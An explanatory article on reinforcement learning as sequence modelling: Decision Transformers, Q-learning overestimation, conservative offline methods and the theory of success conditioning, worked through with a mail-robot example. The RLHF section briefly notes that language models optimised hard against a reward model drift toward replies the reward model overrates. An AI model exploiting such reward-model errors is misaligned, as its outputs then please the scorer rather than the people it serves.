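# Decision transformers and return-conditioned prediction: reinforcement learning as sequence modelling, in control and in language-model alignment

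## Background: learning to act from rewards, and predicting sequences

Return-conditioned prediction is a way of training a machine to act. Engineers take recordings of past behaviour, label them with the reward that followed, and train a model to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label. At run time they set the label to a high reward and carry out the action the model predicts. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer of 2021, which uses the kind of neural network found in large language models. Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models themselves. The method applies a technique from language modelling, predicting the next item in a sequence, to the reinforcement learning problem of learning to act from rewards. Weaknesses in some older reinforcement learning methods made a new approach attractive.

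### States, actions, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward* and arrives in a new state. The agent chooses actions according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents these ideas in their standard form, the Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

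A robot carries mail from the lobby of a building to an office. It can reach the corridor outside the office directly from the lobby or through the yard. Each move gives a reward of −1 and a delivery adds 10, so the last move brings a reward of 9. One complete run is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, which is −1 + 9 = 8 by the direct route and −1 − 1 + 9 = 7 through the yard. The *return-to-go* is the part of that sum still to come, so on the direct route it is 8 in the lobby and 9 in the corridor.

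Many algorithms also multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. The mail robot example doesn't need one.

The goal is a policy with the highest possible expected return. The agent usually looks for it by trial and error, but trials can be expensive or dangerous, for example when a half-trained policy treats patients. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no further trials. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recordings. Suppose the building's log holds a hundred deliveries that human operators steered, half of them direct and half through the yard. The behaviour policy then picks each route with probability one half, and its average return is 7.5.

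### Value functions and bootstrapping

Most older methods learn a *value function*, which estimates the return to expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. The second kind is usually written Q(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action. An agent with accurate Q-values does not need to plan, because it can take the action with the highest value.

The values at neighbouring steps constrain each other. If the agent acts as well as possible from the next step onwards, then

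Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. (If chance affects the next state, the right-hand side is an average over the possibilities.) This is the Bellman equation. *Q-learning* turns it into a training rule: compute the right-hand side from the current estimates, call the result the target, and move Q(s, a) some way towards it.

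The mail robot starts with every estimate at 0, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. On the first direct delivery, the target for leaving the lobby is −1 + 0 = −1, which is far too low, while the target for entering the office is 9, which is right. On the second delivery, the target for leaving the lobby becomes −1 + 9 = 8, which is also right, because information about the reward has now moved back one step.

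*Bootstrapping* means training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate. Its advantage is that an update in the yard can use what was learned about the corridor from earlier deliveries, even if none of them went near the yard. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and train towards the return that actually followed. This target contains no estimates, but it reflects everything the behaviour policy did afterwards, including its mistakes, as well as luck.

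### Why the estimates come out too high

The maximum in the Bellman equation tends to be too high when it is taken over estimated values. Suppose a state offers five actions, all truly worth 0, and the learner's estimate of each has an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the five averages about 1.16, because the maximum selects the estimate with the largest error, and at least one error is positive 31 times out of 32. The average excess is 0.56 with two actions and 1.54 with ten.

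Bootstrapping then passes the error to earlier states. If a similar state comes one step earlier, with five actions that give no reward and all lead to the first state, the targets for those actions average 1.16 instead of 0. With fresh noise added, the largest estimate averages about 2.33. By the tenth state in such a chain, it averages 11.6, even though no action gives any reward.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, simulated a single update in this set-up and showed the bias growing with the number of actions. They also proved that the errors need not be independent. If five estimates have errors that cancel exactly, with an average squared error of 1, the largest still exceeds the truth by at least 0.5.

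Overestimation would be harmless if it raised every value by the same amount, because the ranking of the actions would stay the same. In practice the errors differ across states and actions, which distorts the ranking. The same paper examined DQN, a system that combines Q-learning with a deep neural network and learnt to play Atari video games from the screen. On six games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns its trained policy collected, and the estimates consistently ended up too high. In the two most extreme games, the score fell as the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, so that an overestimate by the first is less likely to enter the target.

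Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation, because its second network is a delayed copy of the first and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions on different samples of experience and used each to evaluate the other's choices. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

### The deadly triad

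Value estimates can also diverge when a method combines three ingredients that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, named the *deadly triad*. The first is function approximation, where a neural network replaces a table of values, so changing the estimate for one state shifts the estimates for others. The second is bootstrapping. The third is off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another produced.

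van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the mechanism with a two-state example from 1997. State 1 leads to state 2, and all rewards are 0, so the true values are 0 as well. The approximator has a single adjustable weight w; it gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. Let w start at 1 and let the discount factor be 0.9. The target for state 1 is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the update raises w. But raising w also raises the value of state 2, which raises the next target. If training keeps updating state 1 and neglects state 2, w grows forever. Updating state 2 as often as the agent would really visit it pulls w back down to 0, and this is why the source of the data matters.

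To test how often this happens outside toy examples, the same researchers ran variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game. Their scoring rules meant that no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above that limit. Across the experiments, estimates often exceeded a million but usually returned to the plausible range, and they never grew without bound. "Deadly" is therefore too strong a word for DQN on Atari, though such large temporary errors are still a concern. Van Hasselt and colleagues also found that training was more stable when the learner added up several observed rewards before it bootstrapped. Contrary to their expectations, larger networks made training less stable, which complicates hopes of repeating in reinforcement learning the gains that language modelling has made from size.

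The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes such divergence to the fact that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective. Their training targets change as the network learns, whereas those in ordinary supervised learning stay fixed. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) therefore recommends preferring data from the policy being trained, though it cites a case where training diverges even with such data. Offline learning cannot use this remedy because all of its data comes from some other policy.

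### Conservative value learning

Offline learning also makes overestimation harder to correct. Suppose the corridor in the mail robot's building has a goods lift that no operator ever used. The lift sticks between floors, and the true value of taking it is −20. The network still outputs a value for this action, and with no examples in the log, that value might be 15. An agent free to experiment would try the lift, get stuck and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't. The maximum over actions then selects the 15, so the target for moving from the lobby to the corridor becomes −1 + 15 = 14 instead of 8, and the finished policy sends the robot to the lift.

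Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) responded with a method called CQL, in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective that pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the data. The two effects cancel where these actions coincide, but an action that the policy favours and the data lacks is only pushed down. They proved that, with a large enough penalty, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value.

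Other methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty directly. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that, in the simplest case, the penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of times an action appears in the data, so the penalty for an action with four records is five times that for an action with a hundred. Che notes that CQL's penalty can pull estimates far from the truth, and the underlying bootstrapping remains. In the worst cases theorists have constructed, bootstrapping errors multiply at every step and the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

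In their own benchmarks, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL often reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. They also reported that, on several datasets of human behaviour, CQL was the only offline method that did better than copying the humans.

### Behaviour cloning

The copying in question is *behaviour cloning*. It treats the log as a set of worked examples, with the state as the question and the recorded action as the answer, and trains a model to give the same answers. There is no value function, no bootstrapping and no maximum. Rewards play no part either, so a perfect clone of the mail robot's operators would go through the yard half the time and average 7.5, just as they did. (Filtered behaviour cloning copies only the best-scoring trajectories.)

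Small mistakes compound in cloning. A mistake takes the agent into a state that the log does not cover, where its next action is less reliable and can take it further away still. Levine and colleagues show that, in the worst case, if the clone errs with probability ε on the recorded states, the expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps can grow in proportion to H²ε. If an expert can label the states that the clone itself reaches, the growth is only in proportion to Hε. For an episode of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these quantities are 10 and 0.1. The result already assumes that every recorded action was the best one available, so better demonstrations do not remove the problem. Return-conditioned prediction also trains only on recorded states, so it is exposed to the same drift.

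### Predicting the next token

A language model is in a sense a behaviour clone of people who write. Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network to make the token that came next in the text more likely. These targets stay fixed throughout training. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target token, which is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0 for 1.

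Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. In a transformer, each position in the sequence gathers information from other positions through attention, which computes a weighted mix of what those positions contain. For next-token prediction, a *causal mask* sets the weight on every later position to zero so that the network cannot copy the token it is meant to predict. Each prediction then depends only on what came before it, and the network can train on all the positions of a long text in a single pass. To generate text, the model samples a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

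A token can stand for a camera image, a joystick movement or a number as well as a word, so the same procedure applies to trajectories.

### Rewards for language models

A language model trained only to predict will continue a text as its training data would, even if people would prefer a different reply. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train a model towards the replies people prefer. People compare pairs of replies and say which is better. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements by giving each reply a score, and further training adjusts the language model so that its replies score well. Since the reward model makes errors, optimising hard against it tends to find replies that it overrates, much as taking the maximum over five worthless actions picks one whose value is overestimated. RLHF therefore usually includes a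 penalty for moving far from the original model, with distance measured by the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over replies that the new model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for a reply and the original model's. If the original model chose evenly between two replies and the new one chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also not symmetric, and reversing the roles of the two models in this example gives 0.51.

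## How return-conditioned prediction works

Supervised learning needs examples of the right answer, but a log of past behaviour usually records only what the operators did and how much reward followed, not what they should have done. Barto and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich concluded in 2004 that there is, in general, no way to turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one. Return-conditioned prediction avoids this problem by making the return part of the input, which changes what counts as a right answer. The operator's detour through the yard is a poor example of how to earn as much as possible, but it is a correct example of how to earn a return of 7, so it can be used for supervised training when the input includes that return.

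### The relabelling idea and its ancestors

Relabelling was first applied to goals rather than rewards. A robot that sets out for one room and ends up in another has still produced useful data about how to reach the second room. Leslie Kaelbling pointed this out in 1993, and a 2017 method called hindsight experience replay applied the idea to deep networks. Both approaches used the relabelled data to train value functions. In December 2019, several papers introduced methods that imitated the relabelled data directly, without a value function.

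*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses only goals. The agent tries to reach a goal, often misses, and then pairs each state in the trajectory with every later one. The action it took in the earlier state becomes the training label for reaching the later state in h steps. A trajectory of 50 steps gives 1,225 such examples. The agent trains on them, tries again with the new policy and repeats. Including h lets the policy distinguish direct routes from detours. Any trip from the lobby that ends in the office shows a way to reach the office, but only the direct route gets there in two steps. Ghosh and colleagues proved that perfectly imitating the relabelled data gives the best policy for being at the goal when time is up, provided that each action has a certain outcome and the data-collecting policy sometimes tries every action. The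 proof doesn't cover reaching the goal as early as possible.

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) replaced the goal with an amount of reward. The method is called "upside down" because it takes in a return and outputs an action, whereas a value function takes in an action and outputs a predicted return. The input is a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any two moments in a recorded trial define a command that the agent carried out, so a trial of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million training examples. The same data can teach the command "get more than this much", since a stretch that earned 8 is a valid example of earning more than 4.

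In a companion paper, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, define the quantity to learn by counting:

P(a | s, R, h) = N_a(s, R, h) / N(s, R, h).

N(s, R, h) is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s, last h steps and earn R. N_a is the number of those whose first action was a. The mail robot's log of a hundred deliveries has fifty stretches that start in the lobby and earn 8 in two steps. All fifty begin with the direct route, so the formula gives that route a probability of 50/50 = 1. The formula gives 0/0 for a return of 12, because no recorded stretch earned 12. Srivastava and colleagues therefore replace the counts with a trained neural network. The network gives an answer for every command, including commands that match no recording, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the answer will be good.

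Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently arrived at nearly the same algorithm. They also tried labelling each action with its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the behaviour policy's average in that state. In the lobby the operators average 7.5, so the direct route has an advantage of +0.5 and the yard −0.5. This version worked better than labelling with returns, but it needs a learned value function to estimate the average. They acknowledged a significant gap between their method and the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the day.

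Both teams found that network design mattered a great deal. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they appended the requested return to the state as one more input. Both teams did better when the request multiplied signals inside the network, which makes it hard to ignore. A network might otherwise ignore the request because in many states the recorded action hardly depends on the return (in the corridor, every operator enters the office), so it can predict most actions correctly without using the request.

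### The sequence and the network

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, moved the idea into the architecture of language models. They describe the method of Kumar, Peng and Levine as the closest relative of theirs, roughly a Decision Transformer that sees only one step at a time. The Decision Transformer sees a stretch of history, laid out as

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where Rₜ is the return-to-go at step t.

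A decision transformer represents each step of a trajectory as a return-to-go, a state and an action, in that order. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. It comes first because the user asks for a future return, and the causal mask lets the model use only earlier tokens when it predicts an action. If each step were written in the order it occurs, as state, action and reward, the model could use the rewards already collected but not those still to come. The return-to-go is easy to compute during training because the episodes are already complete.

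Three learned linear layers convert returns-to-go, states and actions into vectors of the same length, as the network requires. If the state is an image, a convolutional network replaces the linear layer. To mark when each token occurred, Chen and colleagues learn one vector per time step and add it to all three of that step's tokens, whereas a language model normally gives every position in the text its own code. A GPT-style transformer then processes the last K steps, which make up 3K tokens. K was 20 for simulated walking robots and 30 for most Atari games. These networks are tiny by the standards of language modelling. The one for the walking robots had three layers and vectors of 128 numbers.

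The transformer receives a few steps of history, even though the current state is supposed to be enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps because the logged data mix many policies, and earlier steps help the transformer identify which one produced the actions. This is a hypothesis, although scores did fall sharply on three of four Atari games when they cut the context to a single step.

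At the position of each state token, the network predicts the next action. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action if actions are discrete, and the squared error if they are continuous, such as the force at a joint. Returns-to-go and states serve only as inputs. Chen and colleagues tried predicting them too and saw no improvement.

In the mail robot example, the return token lets the model predict which route the robot takes from the lobby. A behaviour clone, which lacks that token, can do no better than give each route a probability of one half, so its average loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. Putting the return-to-go first gives the two routes different labels, 8 and 7, and the loss can then fall to 0.

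The model may not need all 3K tokens. Each return-to-go differs from the next by the reward received in between, so the older return tokens only repeat the history of past rewards. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this history is redundant whenever the observations and actions already determine everything relevant about the present. Their version leaves return tokens out of the sequence and uses the latest return-to-go to rescale and shift the network's output just before it predicts the action. It beat the original on all nine of their walking datasets. In their control experiment, masking the older return tokens, with no other change, moved scores by at most 1.5 points in either direction. The old tokens therefore do seem to be superfluous, but most of the gain probably came from the new way of feeding in the target,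 which again involves multiplication, rather than from removing redundancy, as they suggest.

The same paper notes, however, that past rewards help if they carry information that the observations lack, or if two states look almost alike but yield very different rewards. A follow-up, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), blends the return-to-go into the state before it enters the transformer. This shortens the sequence by a third, which reduces the compute for attention to 4/9 because that compute grows with the square of the sequence length.

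### One episode by hand

At run time the episode has not happened yet, so the user supplies a target return in place of the computed return-to-go. The model predicts an action, the agent carries it out, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target. It then appends the new target and the new state to the sequence, drops anything older than K steps, and repeats until the episode ends.

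Suppose the user asks the mail robot for a return of 8.

| Step | Target | State | Predicted action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | lobby | take the direct route | −1 |
| 2 | 8 − (−1) = 9 | corridor | enter the office | 9 |
| End | 9 − 9 = 0 | office | | |

In the log, every trip that started from the lobby with a return-to-go of 8 took the direct route, so the model predicts that route. The move into the corridor has a reward of −1, and subtracting it raises the target to 9, which is always the return-to-go in the corridor in the training data. If the user asks for 7 instead, the same network sends the robot through the yard without any retraining, and the target goes from 7 to 8 to 9 to 0.

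The subtraction keeps the target consistent with the recordings as long as events unfold as they did there. Suppose somebody has locked the door on the direct route. The robot tries it, stays in the lobby and loses 1. The target rises to 9, but no recorded trip from the lobby earned more than 8, so the model has to act on a combination of location and target that it never saw in training. Srivastava and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in a simulated lunar landing, where penalties could push the target above any return the agent could achieve. They capped the target at an estimate of the highest possible return.

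### Short paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce their method with a shortest-path problem on a graph of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. One node is the goal, and every step spent elsewhere gives a reward of −1, so the return is minus the length of the path. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, yet the trained model produced paths whose lengths closely matched the shortest possible ones.

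It did so with an addition that the paper's other experiments do not use. The model predicts a probability for each possible return from the current node, and the program multiplies this by a preference for short paths, so nobody has to supply the length of the shortest path. A path of length k gets the weight (T + 1 − k)^10, where T is the maximum length of a walk. For T = 10, a two-step path has a weight of 9^10 and a five-step path has 6^10, a ratio of about 58. Even if the model gives the five-step path twenty times the probability, the two-step path is still favoured by nearly three to one. A path with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero after weighting, so the preference raises the target return only within the range that the model predicts is possible.

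Most of the short paths already appeared in the random walks, so the model only had to pick them out, but 15.8% were new, assembled from pieces of different walks. This is called *stitching*, and it can easily fail. Suppose one recorded walk goes from A to B and then takes four more steps to reach the goal, while another goes from C to B and straight on to the goal. The path from A through B to the goal takes two steps, but no recorded walk follows it. Under the ordinary run-time loop, a user who asks for the recorded return of −5 at A has a target of −4 at B, which leads to the four-step route. Asking for −2 at A might work, but no recorded walk from A has that return. In the puzzle, the model predicts a new return at every node, so it could switch to −1 at B. To do so, it would have to generalise rather than reproduce the log, because the earlier returns remain in the context and a −5 in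 the log is always followed by a −4.

The puzzle is also a favourable case, because moves along a link always succeed and the log is large for the size of the graph. Even if every node led to every other, there would be only 380 links, and 10,000 recorded steps would cover each about 26 times on average. The puzzle shows that a model can use return labels to extract good behaviour from aimless data, but it is weak evidence that this will work in general.

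### Predicting everything and planning

In the same month, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) published a similar method, the Trajectory Transformer, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. It also trains a small GPT-style network on recorded trajectories, but the network predicts states, rewards and returns-to-go as well as actions. The method can therefore generate possible continuations of an episode and choose actions by comparing them, without the user setting a target return.

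Janner and colleagues make trajectories look like text by dividing the range of every measurement into intervals and treating each interval as a word. A robot with 11 sensor readings and 3 joints then needs 16 tokens per step (11 for the readings, 3 for the joints, and one each for the reward and the return-to-go), while the Decision Transformer needs three. The longer sequences help the model predict accurately. For a simulated humanoid, its predicted movements still looked like the real ones after 100 steps, while a standard model that predicts one step at a time lost accuracy after a few dozen.

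Planning uses *beam search*, a standard way of generating text. The program extends each of a small number of partial sequences in several ways, keeps the best and repeats. In text generation, the best sequences are the most probable ones. Janner and colleagues generate probable next steps, then rank the sequences by the rewards predicted so far plus the predicted return-to-go. From the lobby, the direct route scores −1 + 9 = 8 and the yard −1 + 8 = 7. The robot carries out the first action of the winning sequence, then plans again from wherever it ends up.

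This procedure picks a maximum over learned predictions, the step that causes overestimation in Q-learning. The Trajectory Transformer guards against this by ranking only continuations to which it assigns high probability. No operator in the log ever took the goods lift, so the lift should rarely appear in those continuations. Janner and colleagues therefore say that the method needs no explicit pessimism. They compare searching freely for the actions that score best under a learned model to constructing an adversarial example, an input designed to fool a classifier.

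Choosing an action with this method could take several seconds, which is too slow for controlling most physical systems in real time. Another drawback is that the predicted returns-to-go reflect the return the behaviour policy went on to achieve, which may be much lower than the planner could achieve. In large mazes with a single reward at the exit, these estimates were too uninformative to guide the search. Janner and colleagues replaced them with a Q-function trained by bootstrapping, and suggested that combining the planner with a Q-function in this way may be the most practical form of the idea.

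### What the method avoids

The Decision Transformer does not use bootstrapping. Its labels are sums of recorded rewards, which can be computed before training and do not change during it. The labels therefore cannot diverge as the targets did in the two-state example, even though the other two parts of the deadly triad are still present. Reward information also reaches early actions immediately, without the second delivery that Q-learning needed, because the first move has the label 8 from the start of training.

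The decision transformer also doesn't discount rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives 300 steps later is worth 0.49 today, so an agent maximising discounted return would choose a reward of 1 now instead. Chen and colleagues object that discounting can cause such short-sighted behaviour, and Schmidhuber calls it a distortion of the real problem. Undiscounted sums avoid this, at least when episodes end and the sums stay finite. Methods in this family don't have to use undiscounted sums, since the Trajectory Transformer and Kumar, Peng and Levine both use discounted returns.

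The third omission is the maximum over a learned value function. Methods like CQL use pessimism to counteract the errors that this maximum picks out. The Decision Transformer never searches for the highest-rated action, so Chen and colleagues conjecture that it does not need pessimism. They did not test this conjecture separately.

The conjecture is convincing for targets within the recorded range. When the return-to-go is 9, training gives the lift almost no probability in the corridor, because every recorded operator entered the office. The argument is weaker outside that range. If the user asks for 20, the log contains nothing to constrain the network's output, just as it contained nothing to constrain the Q-network's value for the lift. But a person chooses how far to go beyond the data, whereas in Q-learning the maximum sets this automatically at every update. The labels are observed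 returns, so they also reflect luck and the operators' later mistakes.

### Choosing the target return

Q-learning needs no target return because it always tries to maximise return. In return-conditioned prediction, someone has to choose the target, and choosing well requires some knowledge of which returns are achievable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* explains that a target that is too low makes the agent copy mediocre behaviour, while one that is too high conditions the model on returns outside its training data.

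Kumar, Peng and Levine look for the distribution of trajectories with the highest expected return, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the recorded distribution. The solution multiplies the recorded probability of each trajectory by exp(Z/β), where Z is its return, and rescales the results. A smaller β permits a larger departure from the data. Trajectories with the same return keep their relative frequencies, so the model can learn the behaviour for each return by imitation, and all the improvement comes from requesting high returns more often. The operators earn 8 and 7 equally often, so the request should be 8 in 73% of episodes with β = 1 and in 98% with β = 0.25.

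Researchers have mostly chosen target returns by rules of thumb. Srivastava and colleagues use the average return of the best episodes so far when they test the agent, and add up to one standard deviation when they want it to explore. Chen and colleagues set their targets by hand. For the Atari games Breakout and Pong they used roughly the highest return in the data, and for Qbert and Seaquest about five times that. For two of the walking robots they used an expert's return, but for a third, HalfCheetah, half the expert's return worked better. This is a problem for offline learning, because finding the best target requires trying out the policy as well as studying the log. Programs also usually divide returns by a constant before feeding them to the model. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that the return can swamp the other inputs if the constant is too small, and that the model may ignore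 the return if the constant is too large.

Later methods use another network to choose the target. According to *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025), Reinformer predicts the target by *expectile regression*. This is ordinary regression with a heavier penalty for predictions that are too low than for those that are too high, so the prediction falls near the top of the recorded range. If the penalty for a low prediction is nine times as heavy, the prediction for the lobby, where returns of 7 and 8 are equally common, is 7.9. The Autotuned Decision Transformer instead takes its targets from value functions trained by a form of Q-learning, which brings back the bootstrapping that the original method removed.

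## Theory: what imitating success optimises

Engineers train a return-conditioned model to predict actions, but they use it to obtain rewards. To see how well prediction serves that purpose, suppose training succeeds completely, so that the model outputs the exact probability of every action given the state and the return that followed. Probability theory then determines how this ideal model acts and how much better it does than the policy that produced the data.

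### The conditioned policy

Srivastava and colleagues defined their target by counting: of the recorded stretches that earned the requested return, what share began with each action? Dividing both counts by the number of recorded visits to the state turns them into probabilities, and the result is Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, outcome) = π₀(a | s) · P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s).

Here π₀ is the behaviour policy, and the outcome can be a return of exactly 8, a return above some threshold, or success at a task. The conditioned policy's probability of an action is the behaviour policy's probability of that action, multiplied by the chance of the outcome after the action and divided by the overall chance of the outcome.

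An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. The chance of the outcome after an action also depends on the behaviour policy, which is assumed to make all the later choices. If the outcome is success, with a reward of 1, this chance is the behaviour policy's Q-value. Conditioning on success therefore weights actions by their Q-values, even though the method trains no value function. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives this weighting and proves that, for a single goal, the conditioned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

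### A one-step example

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The behaviour policy picks action a 90% of the time and action b 10% of the time. Action a succeeds 20% of the time it is picked, and b succeeds 80% of the time. In a hundred trials, a produces an average of 18 successes and b produces 8, so the success rate is 26%. Since 18 of the 26 successes came from a, the policy conditioned on success picks a with probability 18/26, or about 69%, and b with probability 8/26, or about 31%. Its success rate is 18/26 × 20% + 8/26 × 80%, or about 38%.

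An agent that maximised success would always pick b and succeed 80% of the time. The conditioned policy picks the worse action more often, because most of the successes in the data came from it. *Generative Actor Critic* (Qin, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes conditioning on a return and maximising the expected return as two different queries to the same model of the data.

The size of the gain follows from the formula. Write Q for the success chance of an action and V for the average of Q under the behaviour policy. The conditioned policy picks each action with probability π₀Q/V, so its success rate is the average of Q² divided by V. The gain is then

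(average of Q² − V²) / V = Var(Q) / V,

the variance of the success chances divided by their mean. In the example the variance is 0.9 × 0.06² + 0.1 × 0.54² = 0.0324, and 0.0324/0.26 is about 0.125, which is the rise from 26% to 38%. A variance is never negative, so exact conditioning on success cannot make this agent worse. The gain is zero if every action succeeds equally often, or if the behaviour policy always does the same thing.

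The agent can also act with the new policy, collect new data and condition again. Each round multiplies the odds of b against a by 80/20 = 4, so they go from 1:9 to 4:9 to 16:9. After the second round the agent picks b 64% of the time and succeeds 58% of the time. A third round brings the success rate to 73%.

### The problem that success conditioning solves

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, extended this analysis to multi-step episodes that end in success or failure. The central result is that the conditioned policy exactly solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods estimate how much a changed policy would gain, then maximise that estimate while limiting how far the policy may move, because the estimate is reliable only near the old policy. TRPO and its approximation PPO, two of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, are trust-region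 methods.

The estimate, L(π), takes the states that the old policy visits and adds up the average advantage of the new policy's actions there. It ignores the fact that the new policy will visit different states. Russo proved that the conditioned policy maximises L(π) subject to

Σ d⁺(s) · χ²(s) ≤ Σ d⁺(s) · I(s),

where both sums run over states and d⁺(s) is the average number of visits to state s in successful episodes. The *chi-squared divergence* χ²(s) measures how far the policy has moved: for each action, divide the new probability by the old one, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over actions with the old probabilities. I(s) is what Russo calls the *action-influence*, the variance of the success chances in that state divided by the square of their mean.

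In the one-step example, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.77 for a and 3.08 for b, so the divergence is 0.9 × 0.23² + 0.1 × 2.08², or about 0.48. The action-influence, 0.0324/0.26², and the gain as a fraction of the old success rate, 0.125/0.26, are also about 0.48. Russo proved that these three quantities are equal in every state if the gain is measured by changing the policy at that step alone. When the policy changes at later steps too, the chance of success from each state rises by at least this fraction.

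The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which implies that the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one is 1 plus the action's advantage divided by V. The estimated gain is an average of products, whose two factors are the ratio minus 1 and the advantage divided by V. The constraint limits the average square of the first factor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product is then largest when the two factors are proportional, and conditioning makes them equal.

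In TRPO an engineer chooses the limit, whereas here it is set by the action-influence, which depends only on the behaviour policy and the task. This limit may not be a good one. The same proof covers longer steps in the same direction, each with a looser limit, as long as no probability becomes negative. A step twice as long would make the agent pick b 52% of the time and succeed 51% of the time, and a step 4.3 times as long would make it always pick b. The theorem shows that conditioning moves the policy in a sensible direction, but the length of the step comes from Bayes' rule and not from comparing the benefit of a longer step with its risk.

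The chi-squared divergence also heavily penalises making rare actions more common. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in 10,000 times, and the divergence is limited to 1. The new policy can then take that action up to about 1% of the time, whereas the same limit on the KL divergence from the behaviour policy would allow about 16%. Dropping actions adds much less to the chi-squared divergence, so a conditioned policy can concentrate on one action if the behaviour policy took it often.

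Russo's analysis also shows that imitating success is closely related to REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network's weights in the direction that most increases its expected reward. If an engineer takes a single training step towards imitating the successful episodes, collects fresh episodes with the updated policy and repeats, each step points in exactly the direction that REINFORCE would take. The two methods differ only when training continues on the same batch of episodes, as it does in offline learning.

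### Steps that are too small

Conditioning on success achieves little when actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time, another 50.5%, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. Conditioning changes the split to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005% and closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. With enough data, it would be easy to identify the better option and always choose it, whereas repeated conditioning would need about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time.

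An engineer can detect this failure without running new trials. The relative gain equals the divergence between the old and new policies, so a small divergence means little improvement. The engineer can estimate it by comparing the two models' action probabilities on the successful recordings.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, show that if the step is repeated indefinitely with exact values, the policy converges to the best one that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In one-step problems, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value grows only with log(1/ε), though the constant becomes very large when the two best actions are nearly equal in value. For longer problems with discounting, their bound grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. These are worst-case limits,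 and typical problems may need fewer rounds. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, needs only about log(1/ε) rounds in the same discounted problems. Brun and Sun argue that slowness has a benefit, since the policy never changes drastically between rounds and keeps trying every action it started with. An offline learner can complete only the first round, because the second needs new data.

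### The wrong definition of success

The guarantee concerns the outcome the model conditions on, which may differ from what the user wants. Many tasks give a graded return instead of success or failure. Russo describes scaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labelling each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The success rate then equals the average scaled return, and all the results carry over.

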